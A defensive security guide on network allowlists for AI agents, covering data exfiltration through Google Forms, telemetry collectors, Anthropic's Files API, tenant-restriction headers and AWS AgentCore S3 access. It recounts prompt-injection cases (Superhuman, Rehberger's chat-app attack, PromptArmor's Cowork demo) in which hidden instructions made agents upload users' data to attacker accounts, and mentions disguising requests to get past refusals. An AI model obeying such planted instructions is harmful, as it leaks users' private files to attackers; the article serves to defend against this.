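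Allowlist entries for exact hostnames also go out of date. Under Azure's older naming scheme, a stranger can register an application's name after the organisation deletes the application, and the old entry then points to the stranger's code. Azure's newer names include a random string, which makes this much harder. Willison describes a similar mistake at Salesforce, whose content rules for its Agentforce product still permitted an ordinary domain after its registration had lapsed. Researchers at Noma Security registered the domain and showed that they could receive customers' sales contacts there. Salesforce corrected the rules and added a check on the links its agent produces. When a team shuts down a function, it should remove the allowlist entry at the same time.

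### Hosted forms

An attacker can collect data on a trusted domain with a Google Form, without writing any code. PromptArmor warns that a GET request to `docs.google.com` can carry a form response in its URL, so limiting the agent to read-only requests doesn't prevent this.

Willison reported in January 2026 that the email program Superhuman had this problem. When a user asked its AI assistant to summarise recent mail, instructions in one hostile message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to an attacker's form. Superhuman's content rules let the program load images from `docs.google.com`, and requesting a supposed image from that domain submitted the form. Superhuman treated the report as a high priority and fixed the problem.

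Unlike a function, a form can't compute a reply, but straightforward theft doesn't require one, and a form is quicker to set up. It may also look less suspicious in a log, since employees often fill in Google Forms.

The remedy for image rules is to leave out `docs.google.com`. An agent that works on the organisation's documents needs the host, but a proxy with TLS inspection can block the Forms paths or permit only the organisation's own forms. Data could still leave through documents, because an agent signed in to Google may be able to write to one that the attacker has shared with it. PromptArmor notes that Google's APIs offer further ways to send data out.

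## Analytics and error-reporting collectors on allowlists

A telemetry collector accepts analytics events, logs or error reports from programs over the internet and stores them in a customer's account, much as a Google Form stores whatever people submit. Google Analytics, which measures website traffic, is a very common one. In 2020 thieves used it to steal payment-card details from online shops whose content rules allowed connections to it.

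### The card thefts of 2020

In web skimming, a thief plants code in a shop's web pages to copy what customers type and send it to the thief. A shop can try to block this with a Content-Security-Policy, the browser rule Microsoft used to repair Bing Chat, which can also list the hosts a page may send data to. Securelist's *Web skimming with Google Analytics* reports that thieves often registered misspelt versions of Google's domain to make the traffic less conspicuous, but some used Google's real domain. Shops that relied on Google Analytics had to allow the real domain anyway, and administrators did so with the wildcard `*.google-analytics.com`.

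Anyone can open an Analytics account and get a tracking ID from Google. The site's owner puts the ID in the site's pages, which include it in every event they send. One page can report to several accounts, so the thieves added their own ID, and their code sent Analytics events containing whatever the customer had typed. According to Sansec's *Digital skimmer runs entirely on Google, defeats CSP* (2020), the code encrypted the card details first, and the thieves then collected them from the Analytics dashboard. The planted code also loaded from Google's storage service, so the browser had little need to contact an unfamiliar server.

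Sansec, which sells malware scanners for online shops, had tracked the campaign since 17 March and found it in several dozen shops. Kaspersky, the security company behind Securelist, counted about two dozen in *Attackers have found a new way to steal online shoppers’ payment details* (2020), published on 22 June, the same day as Sansec's report. The two counts probably overlap, since both companies describe the same hidden debugging switch and notes in broken English.

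Many more sites were open to the method. HUMAN Security's *Exfiltrating User's Private Data Using Google Analytics to Bypass CSP* (2020), written at PerimeterX before the two companies merged, examined a March 2020 scan of the top three million domains. About 210,000 had a Content-Security-Policy, and 17,000 of those allowed Google Analytics, making it the most commonly allowed domain. This 8% share was probably much higher among sites that restricted where data could go, since most of the 210,000 used the policy for little beyond things like forcing encrypted connections. PerimeterX demonstrated the problem on Twitter's login page, where a short added script could send a username and password to PerimeterX's own Analytics account.

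The Content-Security-Policy allowed requests to both the shop's Google Analytics account and the thief's because both used the same hostname. Such a policy can also restrict the URL path, but not the query string, which is one place the tracking ID can go. PerimeterX's script put the ID in the request body, which URL rules don't cover. Sansec called the policy "practically worthless" on a site that already uses Google Analytics. That slightly overstates the problem, since the policy still blocks unlisted hosts, but it is about right for a thief who knows to send the data to their own Analytics account.

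SensePost's *Dress Code* showed in 2023 that Hotjar, another analytics service, has the same weakness as Google Analytics. Chrome has since been testing a stricter rule that, according to CentralCSP's *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser*, covers every kind of outgoing connection, including font requests. A shop that uses Google Analytics would still have to add it to the allowlist.

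### Keys that anyone may hold

An ingest key is the identifier in a telemetry request that determines which account stores the data. Google's tracking ID is one example. Other collectors have different names for their keys, and several of these keys are meant to be publicly visible.

Sentry, which collects error reports from software, gives each project a Data Source Name (DSN), a web address containing a public key, a host and a project number. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says a DSN is safe to publish because it only lets the holder submit events, and Sentry's support staff tell customers that a DSN visible in a website's code isn't a vulnerability. Companies use Statsig to switch features on for some users and measure the effect. Statsig's *API Keys* lists a client key, for apps that can't keep a key secret, and a secret server key, both of which can log events.

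Datadog and Honeycomb store logs and measurements from running software. Datadog's API keys can only send data, and reading it requires a different kind of key. Datadog has browser and mobile apps use separate client tokens because users could extract an API key from the app. Each Honeycomb ingest key belongs to one environment within a customer's account. It can write telemetry and, if the customer allows it, create datasets (Harley, 2024, *Safer Client-Side Instrumentation with Honeycomb's Ingest-Only API Keys*).

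All these limits protect the account owner rather than the sender. A stranger who finds the key can't use it to read the account's data, but the owner can read everything that arrives. An attacker can therefore put their own ingest key in a planted instruction at almost no risk, since whoever finds it can't use it to inspect or recover the stolen data. A defender can still report the key to the service, which should be able to trace the account.

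A valid key is therefore no evidence that a request is legitimate. A proxy that decrypts traffic to check keys must also inspect every part of the request where the service accepts one, because a rule that reads only the query string would have missed PerimeterX's demonstration.

Public keys also let strangers write data to the organisation's account. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes how the security company Tenet identified 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs, then used fake error reports in Sentry to make coding agents run its code.

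### How an agent could use a stranger's account

Suppose a coding agent's allowlist includes the collector its project uses. An attacker injects an instruction to send a file's contents to that collector as an error message, using the attacker's ingest key. The proxy allows the connection because the host is permitted, and the attacker reads the file in their own dashboard.

This is an inference from the shop thefts and the way collectors assign events, rather than from a demonstration on an agent, but it takes few steps. The thieves needed code running in the customer's browser, a permitted host and an account of their own. An agent that runs shell commands can supply the code, and opening an account is easy. A defender may also have trouble spotting the leak, because a program that reports errors sends data to the collector all day.

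Unlike function hosts, most collectors return little data, so they are a poor way to send the agent further instructions. Statsig may be an exception, because a request made with a Statsig client key can also return configuration set by the account's owner. In principle, an attacker could put instructions in that configuration.

### Sentry's shared host and its customer hosts

PerimeterX suggested that services put the account's identifier in the subdomain or the path, so that administrators could write a rule for it. Sentry had already started doing this in April 2020. Its newer DSNs give each customer a hostname that starts with "o" and the customer's number, followed by `ingest.sentry.io` or a regional version of it.

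Claude Science, Anthropic's application for scientific research, sends its error reports to `o1158394.ingest.us.sentry.io`, which Anthropic includes in its list of domains for network administrators. An administrator can permit that one hostname. According to Anthropic, blocking it stops only the error reports, and installations with telemetry turned off don't send any.

An entry for plain `sentry.io` permits far more. Sentry's *IP Ranges* explains that this host accepts events and also serves Sentry's dashboard and API. Customers whose data is stored in the EU can't receive events through it, but an attacker can choose US storage. Sentry has asked customers who still send events to `sentry.io` to move to the newer hosts, so a project with an old DSN should switch before its administrator narrows the allowlist. A wildcard such as `*.ingest.sentry.io` or `*.ingest.us.sentry.io` would undo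 the benefit of narrowing it, because it matches every customer host of that form.

Sentry doesn't appear to document whether a customer-specific host rejects an event that carries another customer's key. In *Organization Subdomains in DSNs*, Sentry says it introduced these hosts for better traffic routing, rate limiting and abuse prevention, and that it hopes they will simplify allowlists. These aims don't guarantee that the host and key must match.

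Sentry may not require the hostname and key to belong to the same account. Older DSNs have no customer number and still work, which suggests Sentry can find the right project from the rest of the address. A forum thread, *DSN and CNAMES?*, adds that the web-server configuration supplied for self-hosted Sentry didn't check hostnames, though this is weak evidence about the service Sentry runs itself. Preventing abuse would also be a sensible reason for Sentry to check. An organisation can find out by opening two Sentry accounts and sending a harmless event with one account's key to the other's host. If the event appears in the account that owns the key, restricting traffic by hostname alone doesn't keep data out of a stranger's project.

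The narrow entry is worth using even if the test fails, because it excludes the dashboard and API on `sentry.io`, which a program that only submits errors doesn't need. But the administrator would then need a proxy that reads the keys to block those of other customers.

In a firewall that filters by IP address, an allowlist entry for one customer's Sentry host permits every customer's host, because they all share the same few addresses. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes such a firewall in the development container that Anthropic offers as a template for running Claude Code. The template's script looks up the addresses of `sentry.io`, Statsig and several other hosts, then permits those addresses. Formal sells access controls for such problems, and Anthropic may have changed the script since, so anyone using the template may want to check their own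 copy.

### Which program needs the collector

Formal's example raises the more basic question of why the agent's commands should be able to reach Sentry at all. Claude Code reports its own errors there, but the commands the model runs usually don't need access.

Formal notes that when Claude Code runs directly on a developer's machine with its command sandbox on, one proxy setting covers Claude Code's own requests and another covers sandboxed commands. An administrator can therefore leave Sentry out of the commands' allowlist without stopping Claude Code's error reports. Claude Science has a similar division. Anthropic lists the Sentry host among the application's own connections, while traffic from the code that Claude runs goes through a local proxy with its own allowlist.

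In the development container, Claude Code and its commands share one firewall, so every command can also reach the host allowed for Claude Code's error reports. The simplest remedy is to turn off the reports and delete the allowlist entry. The same remedy works for Statsig if nothing else in the container uses it.

Some projects need to send events while the agent works, for example when it is testing the error reporting itself. Sentry offers a program called Relay that an organisation can run on its own domain to forward events. The agent's allowlist then needs only that domain, and Relay connects to Sentry from outside the sandbox. The organisation should first check that its Relay rejects events for other organisations' projects, because otherwise the agent could still send data to them through Relay.

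### What Claude Code reports about itself

The agent's own telemetry can also carry prompts, file paths or secrets to its intended account, even with no attacker involved. The data then reaches a supplier the organisation has chosen, or a monitoring account open to more employees than the original files were.

Anthropic's *Data usage* describes what Claude Code sent as of June 2026 and how to stop it. The first four settings in the table are environment variables, which the user sets to 1. The last goes in Claude Code's settings file.

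| What Claude Code sends | Recipient | When | Setting that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and performance metrics | Anthropic | By default | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
| Error reports | Sentry | By default | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| Conversation history, including code | Anthropic | When the user runs `/feedback` | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` |
| A satisfaction rating, and the session transcript if the user agrees | Anthropic | When the user answers a survey | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` |
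| The hostname of a page the agent is about to fetch | Anthropic | By default | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |

These defaults apply to customers who use Anthropic's own API. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS, the metrics, error reports and feedback uploads are normally off. The surveys and the hostname check remain enabled with every provider.

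Anthropic states that the metrics contain no code or file paths. It does not say the same about the error reports in that document, and describes only their encryption. Software error reports often include file paths, and sometimes the value that caused the failure, so an organisation with sensitive project names might reasonably turn them off first.

Feedback and surveys can send much more, but only after the user acts. A `/feedback` report covers the current session, and the user can add other sessions in the same project from up to the past seven days. Anthropic keeps these reports for five years. The user can also have Claude Code open an issue in a public GitHub repository, so users who choose this option should check the issue's text first.

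After a survey, Claude Code may ask to share the session's transcript. If the user agrees, it removes API keys and tokens whose format it recognises and uploads the rest unchanged, including source code. The upload could easily include a password or an internal token in an unusual format.

Administrators can set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC` to turn off the metrics, error reports, feedback and surveys together. This does not disable the hostname check, which is arguably worth keeping. The check sends Anthropic only the hostname, and without it the page-fetching tool no longer consults Anthropic's blocklist.

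### Telemetry exported to the organisation's own collector

Claude Code can also use OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to export telemetry to a collector that the organisation chooses. Environment variables beginning with `OTEL_` configure the export. Since the organisation controls the receiving account, it can check what arrives for prompts or paths.

In Claude Code's cloud sessions, which run on Anthropic's machines, the agent's commands can use an API key without seeing it, because Anthropic's agent proxy adds the key after the request has left the session's machine. Anthropic states that the telemetry export doesn't go through this proxy, so the proxy can't supply the collector's key. The export does still pass through a separate security proxy, which handles abuse prevention and rate limits for all outbound internet traffic from these sessions.

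The organisation therefore has to put any key the collector requires in the environment's variables. Claude Code withholds the `OTEL_` variables from the commands it runs, which should keep an injected command from simply printing the key. But anyone who uses the environment can read its variables, and in a shared environment that could be the whole organisation. A write-only key, such as Honeycomb's ingest key without permission to create datasets, is the right choice because someone who copied it could send junk to the collector but couldn't read the telemetry already there.

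The export doesn't require the agent's commands to reach the collector either. But Datadog and Honeycomb are on the default allowlist for cloud sessions, so commands there can use them even if the organisation has no account with either.

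## Claude's Files API as storage on a trusted domain

An organisation that doesn't use Datadog can delete it from the allowlist, but deleting the model provider's API is harder because an agent contacts it every time it needs the model's next step. Claude's API, at `api.anthropic.com`, also stores files for any customer who uploads them. Researchers showed in October 2025 and again in January 2026 that an attacker with an ordinary Anthropic account can use this storage to collect a victim's data.

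### An upload from Claude's chat app

Claude's chat app can run code that Claude writes in a container on Anthropic's servers. In 2025 Anthropic gave this code limited network access. The default setting, "package managers only", lets Claude install software from npm, PyPI, GitHub and similar sources. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how Rehberger read the short list of permitted domains and noticed the first entry, `api.anthropic.com`.

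The Files API at that address lets a developer upload a document once and refer to it in later requests. Every customer uploads to the same URL, and the API key sent with the file determines which account receives it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the file then belongs to a workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account, and can be used with any key that has access to that workspace.

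Rehberger planted instructions and his own API key in a document. When the victim asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the victim's most recent conversation to a file and ran code that used the planted key to upload the file to Rehberger's account.

Rehberger reported an upload limit of 30 MB per file, while Anthropic's documentation from that August listed 500 MB. Because the limit applies to each file, an attacker can take more data by having the agent upload several. According to the same documentation, customers can't download files they have uploaded, but this does little to protect the victim because the attacker can attach the file to a conversation and ask Claude what it contains.

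The attack worked on Rehberger's first attempt, but Claude refused many later versions, and a plain-text API key seemed especially likely to trigger a refusal. Rehberger eventually disguised the request well enough to get past these refusals, but he withheld the exact text when he published.

### The same upload from Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It can read, edit and create files in a folder the user gives it. It runs code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system, and an allowlist blocks most connections from the VM. @IT's *「Claude Cowork」にファイル流出の脆弱性 巧妙な間接的プロンプトインジェクションの具体的な中身* (2026) dates Cowork's release to 12 January 2026 and PromptArmor's report of the file leak vulnerability to 14 January.

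PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes an attack on a user who had connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents. The user uploaded a Word file that posed as a Skill, a set of reusable instructions for Claude, and asked Cowork to analyse the folder with it. Claude followed instructions hidden in the Word file in tiny white type and uploaded the largest file it could find, using the attacker's API key. That file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, and PromptArmor could then question Claude about it from the attacker's account. Cowork never asked the user to approve anything.

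PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, also uploaded customer records to an attacker's account, following instructions in an integration guide.

The first version of Cowork couldn't work with `api.anthropic.com` blocked, because the whole agent ran inside the VM, including the loop that sends the conversation to the model and acts on the reply. Anthropic later moved this loop onto the user's system and left only code execution in the VM. In principle, that code doesn't need the API, although some tasks may still call it. It is less clear why the chat app needs access to the host, since installing a package from PyPI doesn't involve Anthropic's API.

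### Why a narrower hostname doesn't help

The allowlist entry was already an exact hostname, and a theft differs from a legitimate upload only in its API key, which is encrypted in transit. Anthropic's server can read the key, but it accepts the upload because the key belongs to a valid customer.

A proxy with TLS inspection could block the upload path and still allow model requests. That would have stopped both demonstrations, but it would also block legitimate uploads and leave the API's other functions usable with anyone's key. Rehberger considered sending himself data through the chat API before he settled on files.

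Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" covering every function an agent can reach at that destination. The company had previously thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations.

### Anthropic's responses

Rehberger reported the chat-app problem on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports. An hour later the report was closed as out of scope, on the grounds that it concerned model safety. He argued that the default network setting was a security flaw because an adversary could exploit it to steal private data. On 30 October Anthropic told him that such reports are in scope and that his had been closed because of a process error.

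Anthropic had since accepted the report as valid, but in January PromptArmor found the same route open in Cowork and described the flaw as "acknowledged but not remediated". Rehberger demonstrated the October flaw in the chat app, though some press coverage, including Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, places it in Claude Code.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's VM and the way it interacts with the API. Anthropic described the finished repair in its post on containment, which Willison (2026) linked to on 30 May as newly published. Anthropic credits an unnamed third party with the disclosure, and Willison identifies the problem as the Files API leak he had covered earlier. Anthropic also writes that its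 custom proxy broke in "our most consequential incident", although it had first closed the problem within an hour.

The post gives no date for the repair, so Cowork users may have been exposed for anything from a few days to more than four months. It also describes the repair only for Cowork, so it is unclear whether the chat app now checks keys. In May, Anthropic's settings page still gave "package managers only" as the default for Claude's code execution, but Anthropic could have added a check without changing that setting. An organisation can test this by opening a second Anthropic account and asking Claude to upload a harmless file with that account's key. Until it has done so, it would be sensible to use the same settings to turn off network access for chats that handle confidential material.

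### How much to expect of the user

At Cowork's launch, Anthropic stressed that users choose which folders and connected services Claude can see. According to Security Boulevard, Anthropic's support page advised users to avoid granting access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Rehberger's report quotes similar advice for the chat app.

PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to ask non-programmers to spot prompt injection. Choosing the folder carefully limits the loss, but expecting users to notice the attack is much less realistic, because they would have had to expand a collapsed command and recognise that an upload to Anthropic's server used somebody else's key.

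Anthropic largely concedes this in a later post. It argues that non-technical workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands, and reports that even Claude Code's users, mostly developers, approved about 93% of permission requests. It also reports that injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. That is good resistance, but an attacker who can keep trying will sometimes succeed, and one upload may be enough to leak the data.

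### Accepting only the agent's own credential

Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy inside the VM to decrypt traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the temporary session token issued to that VM. If injected instructions supply another key, the proxy rejects the request before the file leaves the user's machine. Anthropic put the check in the VM because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

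The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the VM's behalf. The VM's allowlist doesn't apply to the servers' connections, so an attacker might be able to receive data through an address the servers fetch. The token check alone wouldn't stop this, because injected code could use the VM's own valid token.

A check inside the VM is probably weaker than one outside it. Anthropic says that only two of the six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM run outside the VM's operating system, where they would survive an attacker taking full control of that system. If such an attacker could bypass the new proxy, an outer filter that checked only the hostname would allow the upload again.

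An organisation that runs its own agents can put the check on a separate machine or in a separate container, in the proxy that holds its real key and adds it to the agent's requests. What that proxy does with a key that the agent supplies matters:

- If it replaces the key, the upload lands in the organisation's own account. The attacker can't read it, but every employee with access to that workspace can.
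- If it rejects the request, the file goes nowhere, and the security team gets a clear warning, since an agent that holds no key has little reason to send one.

Rejection is usually the better choice, though some client programs always send a placeholder key, which the proxy must recognise. Anthropic accepts both API keys and OAuth tokens, the credentials a program receives when a user signs in, so the proxy must check for both. The agent must also have no other route to the host. If a general egress proxy still permits `api.anthropic.com`, injected code can connect through it with the attacker's key.

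### Tenant-restriction headers

Some services can enforce the restriction themselves. The organisation's proxy decrypts each request and adds a header listing the organisation's own accounts, and the service refuses requests from any other account. Companies mainly use these headers to stop employees from signing in to personal accounts at work, but the headers can also stop an agent from using a stranger's key.

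Anthropic's version suits the Files API case because it covers API keys and `api.anthropic.com`. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes it as available to Enterprise plans and to organisations that use the developer Console. A request from an account that isn't on the header's list receives a 403 error. The proxy must overwrite any copy of the header already in the request. Otherwise, injected code could send its own list naming the attacker's organisation. Anthropic's instructions for Claude for Government, which uses a differently named header, likewise have the proxy remove the client's copy first.

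Anthropic's suggested test sends a request with the organisation's own key, which shows only that permitted traffic still works. The administrator should also send a request from inside the agent's sandbox with a key from an unrelated test account, and confirm that the API rejects it.

OpenAI's header is narrower in scope. The company's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells administrators to apply it only to `chatgpt.com`, where it hides all workspaces except the approved ones. The instructions don't extend it to `api.openai.com`, which developers access with API keys. *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's instructions for its own network service, also lists only `chatgpt.com` and its subdomains for ChatGPT, and it lists GitHub as another service that accepts such headers. Administrators have to block the use of ChatGPT without an account separately.

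The large office suites have had similar controls for longer. The table's information on Microsoft and Google comes from instructions by the proxy suppliers Cato Networks (*Managing Tenant Restrictions for SaaS Apps (Tenant Restrictions Policy)*), Trend Micro and Cloudflare, and its information on Slack comes from Slack's help page.

| Service | Header that the proxy adds | What the header restricts |
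|---|---|---|
| Claude | `anthropic-allowed-org-ids` | Web and desktop use, API keys and OAuth tokens |
| ChatGPT | `ChatGPT-Allowed-Workspace-Id` | Workspaces at `chatgpt.com` |
| Microsoft 365 | `Restrict-Access-To-Tenants` with `Restrict-Access-Context`, or `sec-Restrict-Tenant-Access-Policy` in version 2 | Sign-in, which Microsoft 365 services share |
| Google Workspace | `X-GoogApps-Allowed-Domains` | Google accounts, by the organisation's domain |
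| Slack | `X-Slack-Allowed-Workspaces` with `X-Slack-Allowed-Workspaces-Requester` | Sign-in to workspaces |

The Microsoft and Google headers only restrict sign-ins, so they probably wouldn't have stopped either of Rehberger's attacks. His Azure storage account logged requests from anyone, and his Apps Script ran for callers who hadn't logged in. An attacker might also avoid a sign-in check by supplying a token obtained on another network.

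Even Anthropic's header works only on traffic that passes through the organisation's proxy. The chat app's code runs on Anthropic's servers, so an upload like Rehberger's never reaches the customer's network, and the customer depends on Anthropic to check the key. Cowork runs in a VM on the user's computer, where the header can help only if the VM's traffic goes through the proxy and the VM accepts the proxy's certificate. A laptop used at home may bypass the proxy. If the header's list includes a partner company's organisation, the agent can upload to that company's account too.

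### Other providers' upload endpoints

OpenAI's developer API and Google's Gemini API also accept file uploads and store them in the customer project that the caller's credential belongs to. An agent allowed to reach either host could face the same problem. This is an inference from how the services work, since Rehberger and PromptArmor demonstrated the attack only on Anthropic's API, and an attacker would still need a way to read the file back. Google's Workspace header isn't an obvious remedy, because a Gemini API key belongs to a Google Cloud project, not a Workspace account. For both providers, a proxy that accepts only the organisation's own credential is the safer option.

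Some organisations can remove the provider's public API from the network policy. Anthropic lets them run Cowork with their own inference endpoint (the address that receives model requests) and says the app then sends prompts and files only to that endpoint. Injected code could still try to reach Anthropic's address directly, so the administrator must also remove `api.anthropic.com` from the VM's allowlist and check whether the new endpoint accepts other customers' credentials.

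## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and storage inside a cloud account

An organisation can also run its agents inside its own cloud account, away from the model company's public API and most of the internet. AWS sells a set of services for this called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. One of them, Code Interpreter, runs the code an agent writes in a small virtual machine. In its Sandbox network mode, the code can't connect to the wider internet, but it can reach Amazon S3, where any AWS customer can create a bucket.

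### What each network mode reaches

AWS's *Resource management* describes three modes:

- Public mode lets the code use the whole internet.
- Sandbox mode gives "limited external network access", with S3 available for data.
- VPC mode connects the interpreter to a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network in the customer's own account. The customer decides what that network can reach.

S3 is open in Sandbox mode because customers need it to move data. According to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, the interpreter accepts files of up to 100 MB directly and up to 5 GB through S3. An attacker who can use the same S3 connection can also move files of up to 5 GB.

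Mariusz Gebala, a cloud engineer, tested all three modes on 26 April 2026. His *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) reports that code in Sandbox mode could connect to S3 but not to the three other AWS services he tried or to any outside site. The allowlist's single entry covers every S3 customer. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that sandboxed code could read and write buckets outside the organisation, in some cases without any permissions of its own.

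Gebala considered Sandbox mode acceptable for many jobs that involve untrusted input, provided the interpreter's permissions were too narrow to let it write to an attacker's bucket. Sonrai's result undercuts this advice because narrow permissions don't restrict a request that doesn't use them, although they still limit what the code can steal.

Sonrai doesn't call this a vulnerability. AWS can't know which buckets a customer's code needs, and a new restriction could break existing work. But the name "Sandbox" is easy to misunderstand, and Alchemy's *AWS.BedrockAgentCore reference*, the documentation for a separate deployment tool, labels the mode "no network egress". The compliance check in AWS's own *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* fails any custom interpreter set to Public or Sandbox and passes only those in VPC mode.

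The check covers only interpreters that customers create. AWS also supplies a ready-made one, which Gebala found in the web console but not in the list that AWS's API returns. A script that audits interpreters from that list would miss it, so an organisation would have to check for it by hand.

### Open name lookups and AWS's reply

In March 2026, Phantom Labs, the research team of the security company BeyondTrust, reported that Sandbox mode was not isolated because code inside it could still look up internet hostnames.

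According to BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), AWS received a private report of the problem on 1 September 2025 and reproduced it within days. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but later withdrew it. On 23 December AWS told the researchers that it would instead change the documentation, in which it had promised an environment with no external access.

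AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that Sandbox mode needed name lookups to use S3. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the severity score of 7.5 out of 10 that BeyondTrust says AWS gave the report. The second explains why the code had to look up S3's own hostnames, but not why it could look up others.

Press coverage from March, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, is now out of date in saying that AWS chose not to issue a patch. BeyondTrust added a note that AWS closed the path on 15 April, a month after publication, and both Gebala and Sonrai found that external domain names no longer resolved in Sandbox mode.

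AWS had recommended VPC mode to customers who wanted complete isolation. Gebala's VPC had no route to the internet, but code inside it could look up outside domain names because AWS's default name server resolves any domain. A customer who moves from Sandbox to VPC mode for safety can therefore reopen a path that AWS has closed. Gebala didn't test whether data could reach an outsider this way, but BeyondTrust had already shown that it could from the old Sandbox mode.

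The remedy is Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall, an AWS service that filters name lookups. Gebala allowed only names under `amazonaws.com`, blocked the rest and repeated the test. The outside lookup failed and the AWS names still resolved. A wildcard for `amazonaws.com` is much too broad in a list of permitted connections, but it does less harm in a list of permitted lookups, because Amazon's name servers answer these lookups and other customers don't normally see them.

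### The role that could read every bucket

Code in the interpreter runs with the permissions of an execution role, an AWS identity that the customer attaches when creating the interpreter. The network mode limits where the code can send data, and the role determines most of what it can read.

AWS's starter toolkit for AgentCore creates roles automatically. According to BeyondTrust, the default role could read every S3 bucket in the account. It also had full access to the account's DynamoDB databases and to every password and key in AWS Secrets Manager. Other open-source examples for Code Interpreter used the same role.

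Such a role is especially dangerous in Sandbox mode. Although the role has read-only access to S3, injected code can use it to read a customer list from the company's bucket, then write the list to a stranger's bucket without using the role.

BeyondTrust also points out that Code Interpreter can use a role meant for another part of AgentCore, because each part assumes roles under the same service name. The part that connects agents to other tools may need a stored password, and a hurried developer can easily give its role to an interpreter that draws charts and doesn't need the password.

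Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the toolkit's default roles let one compromised agent read other agents' memories and use every code interpreter in the account. AWS then added a warning to its documentation. According to a summary by Aviatrix, a network security vendor, AWS warns that the default roles are for development and testing only.

The README in AWS's *Bedrock AgentCore Starter Toolkit* now recommends a different tool for new projects. An agent deployed with the old toolkit keeps its role until an administrator replaces the role, so the recommendation doesn't affect existing deployments unless someone checks them.

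### Where a private connection to S3 leads

A VPC has no internet access unless the customer adds it. The customer can create a gateway endpoint to reach S3 from inside the VPC without crossing the internet. The endpoint connects to S3 as a whole, not just the company's own buckets, so it can also reach a bucket that an attacker has just created in the same AWS region.

An endpoint policy limits which accounts and resources can be reached through such a connection. If the customer doesn't write one, AWS applies a default that allows every request. The agent can then send a file to a stranger's bucket without using the internet, and a firewall that monitors only internet traffic won't record the transfer.

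A VPC may have an endpoint like this even if nobody thought about security when adding it. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* strongly recommends one for any agent that runs from a container image, largely because the endpoint is free, while AWS charges for data on the usual route out of a VPC. It also advises customers to restrict the endpoint to the buckets they need.

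### An endpoint policy, line by line

AWS's *Require organization membership to access VPC resources* contains a short policy that limits an S3 endpoint to one organization, AWS's term for a group of accounts that a company manages together. AWS gives each organization an ID, which is `o-1abcde123` in the example.

| Line in the policy | What it does |
|---|---|
| `"Version": "2012-10-17"` | Selects the version of AWS's policy language. Nobody needs to update this date. |
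| `"Sid"`, followed by a name | Labels the statement for human readers and has no effect on access. |
| `"Effect": "Allow"` | Permits requests that match everything below. AWS refuses any request that matches no such statement. |
| `"Principal": "*"` | Matches every caller, including one with no credentials. |
| `"Action": "s3:*"` | Matches every S3 operation, such as reading, writing and deleting. |
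| `"Resource": "*"` | Matches every bucket and every file. |
| `"Condition"` with `"StringEquals"` | Requires both of the next two values to match exactly. |
| `"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-1abcde123"` | Requires the caller's account to belong to the organisation. |
| `"aws:ResourceOrgID": "o-1abcde123"` | Requires the account that owns the bucket to belong to the organisation. |

The last two lines of the policy limit what all three asterisks allow. The policy also grants no access by itself. A request that passes it still needs permission from the role or the bucket.

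The `aws:ResourceOrgID` condition blocks data theft through buckets outside the company's organization. A policy with only `aws:PrincipalOrgID` would let the agent's role write to an attacker's bucket, since the attacker can configure that bucket to accept the role. With only `aws:ResourceOrgID`, an outsider's credentials could still work on any company bucket that accepted them.

This policy is a starting point for a code interpreter. Sonrai advises permitting only the buckets the code needs, which means replacing the asterisk after `"Resource"` with their names. A less strict option is the `aws:ResourceAccount` condition, which AWS describes as limiting access to a single account. Either restriction is worth the effort in a large company, where the organisation may include hundreds of accounts and an agent could copy payroll data to a bucket that much of the staff can read.

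The administrator should also replace `s3:*` with the few operations the code uses. Otherwise the endpoint will let through requests to change a bucket's permissions, which an overly permissive role might be allowed to make.

### Buckets that belong to AWS

The policy as written can stop an agent from starting. AWS keeps some of the files that AgentCore needs in its own buckets, and those fail the test for `aws:ResourceOrgID` because AWS owns them. The customer has to add a separate Allow statement for each kind the agent uses:

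- `prod-<region>-starport-layer-bucket` holds the layers of container images, which AgentCore downloads again from time to time.
- `acr-code-*-<region>-an` holds the code of agents that the customer uploaded as a zip file.
- `acr-storage-*-<region>-an` holds session files, if the customer has turned on persistent storage.

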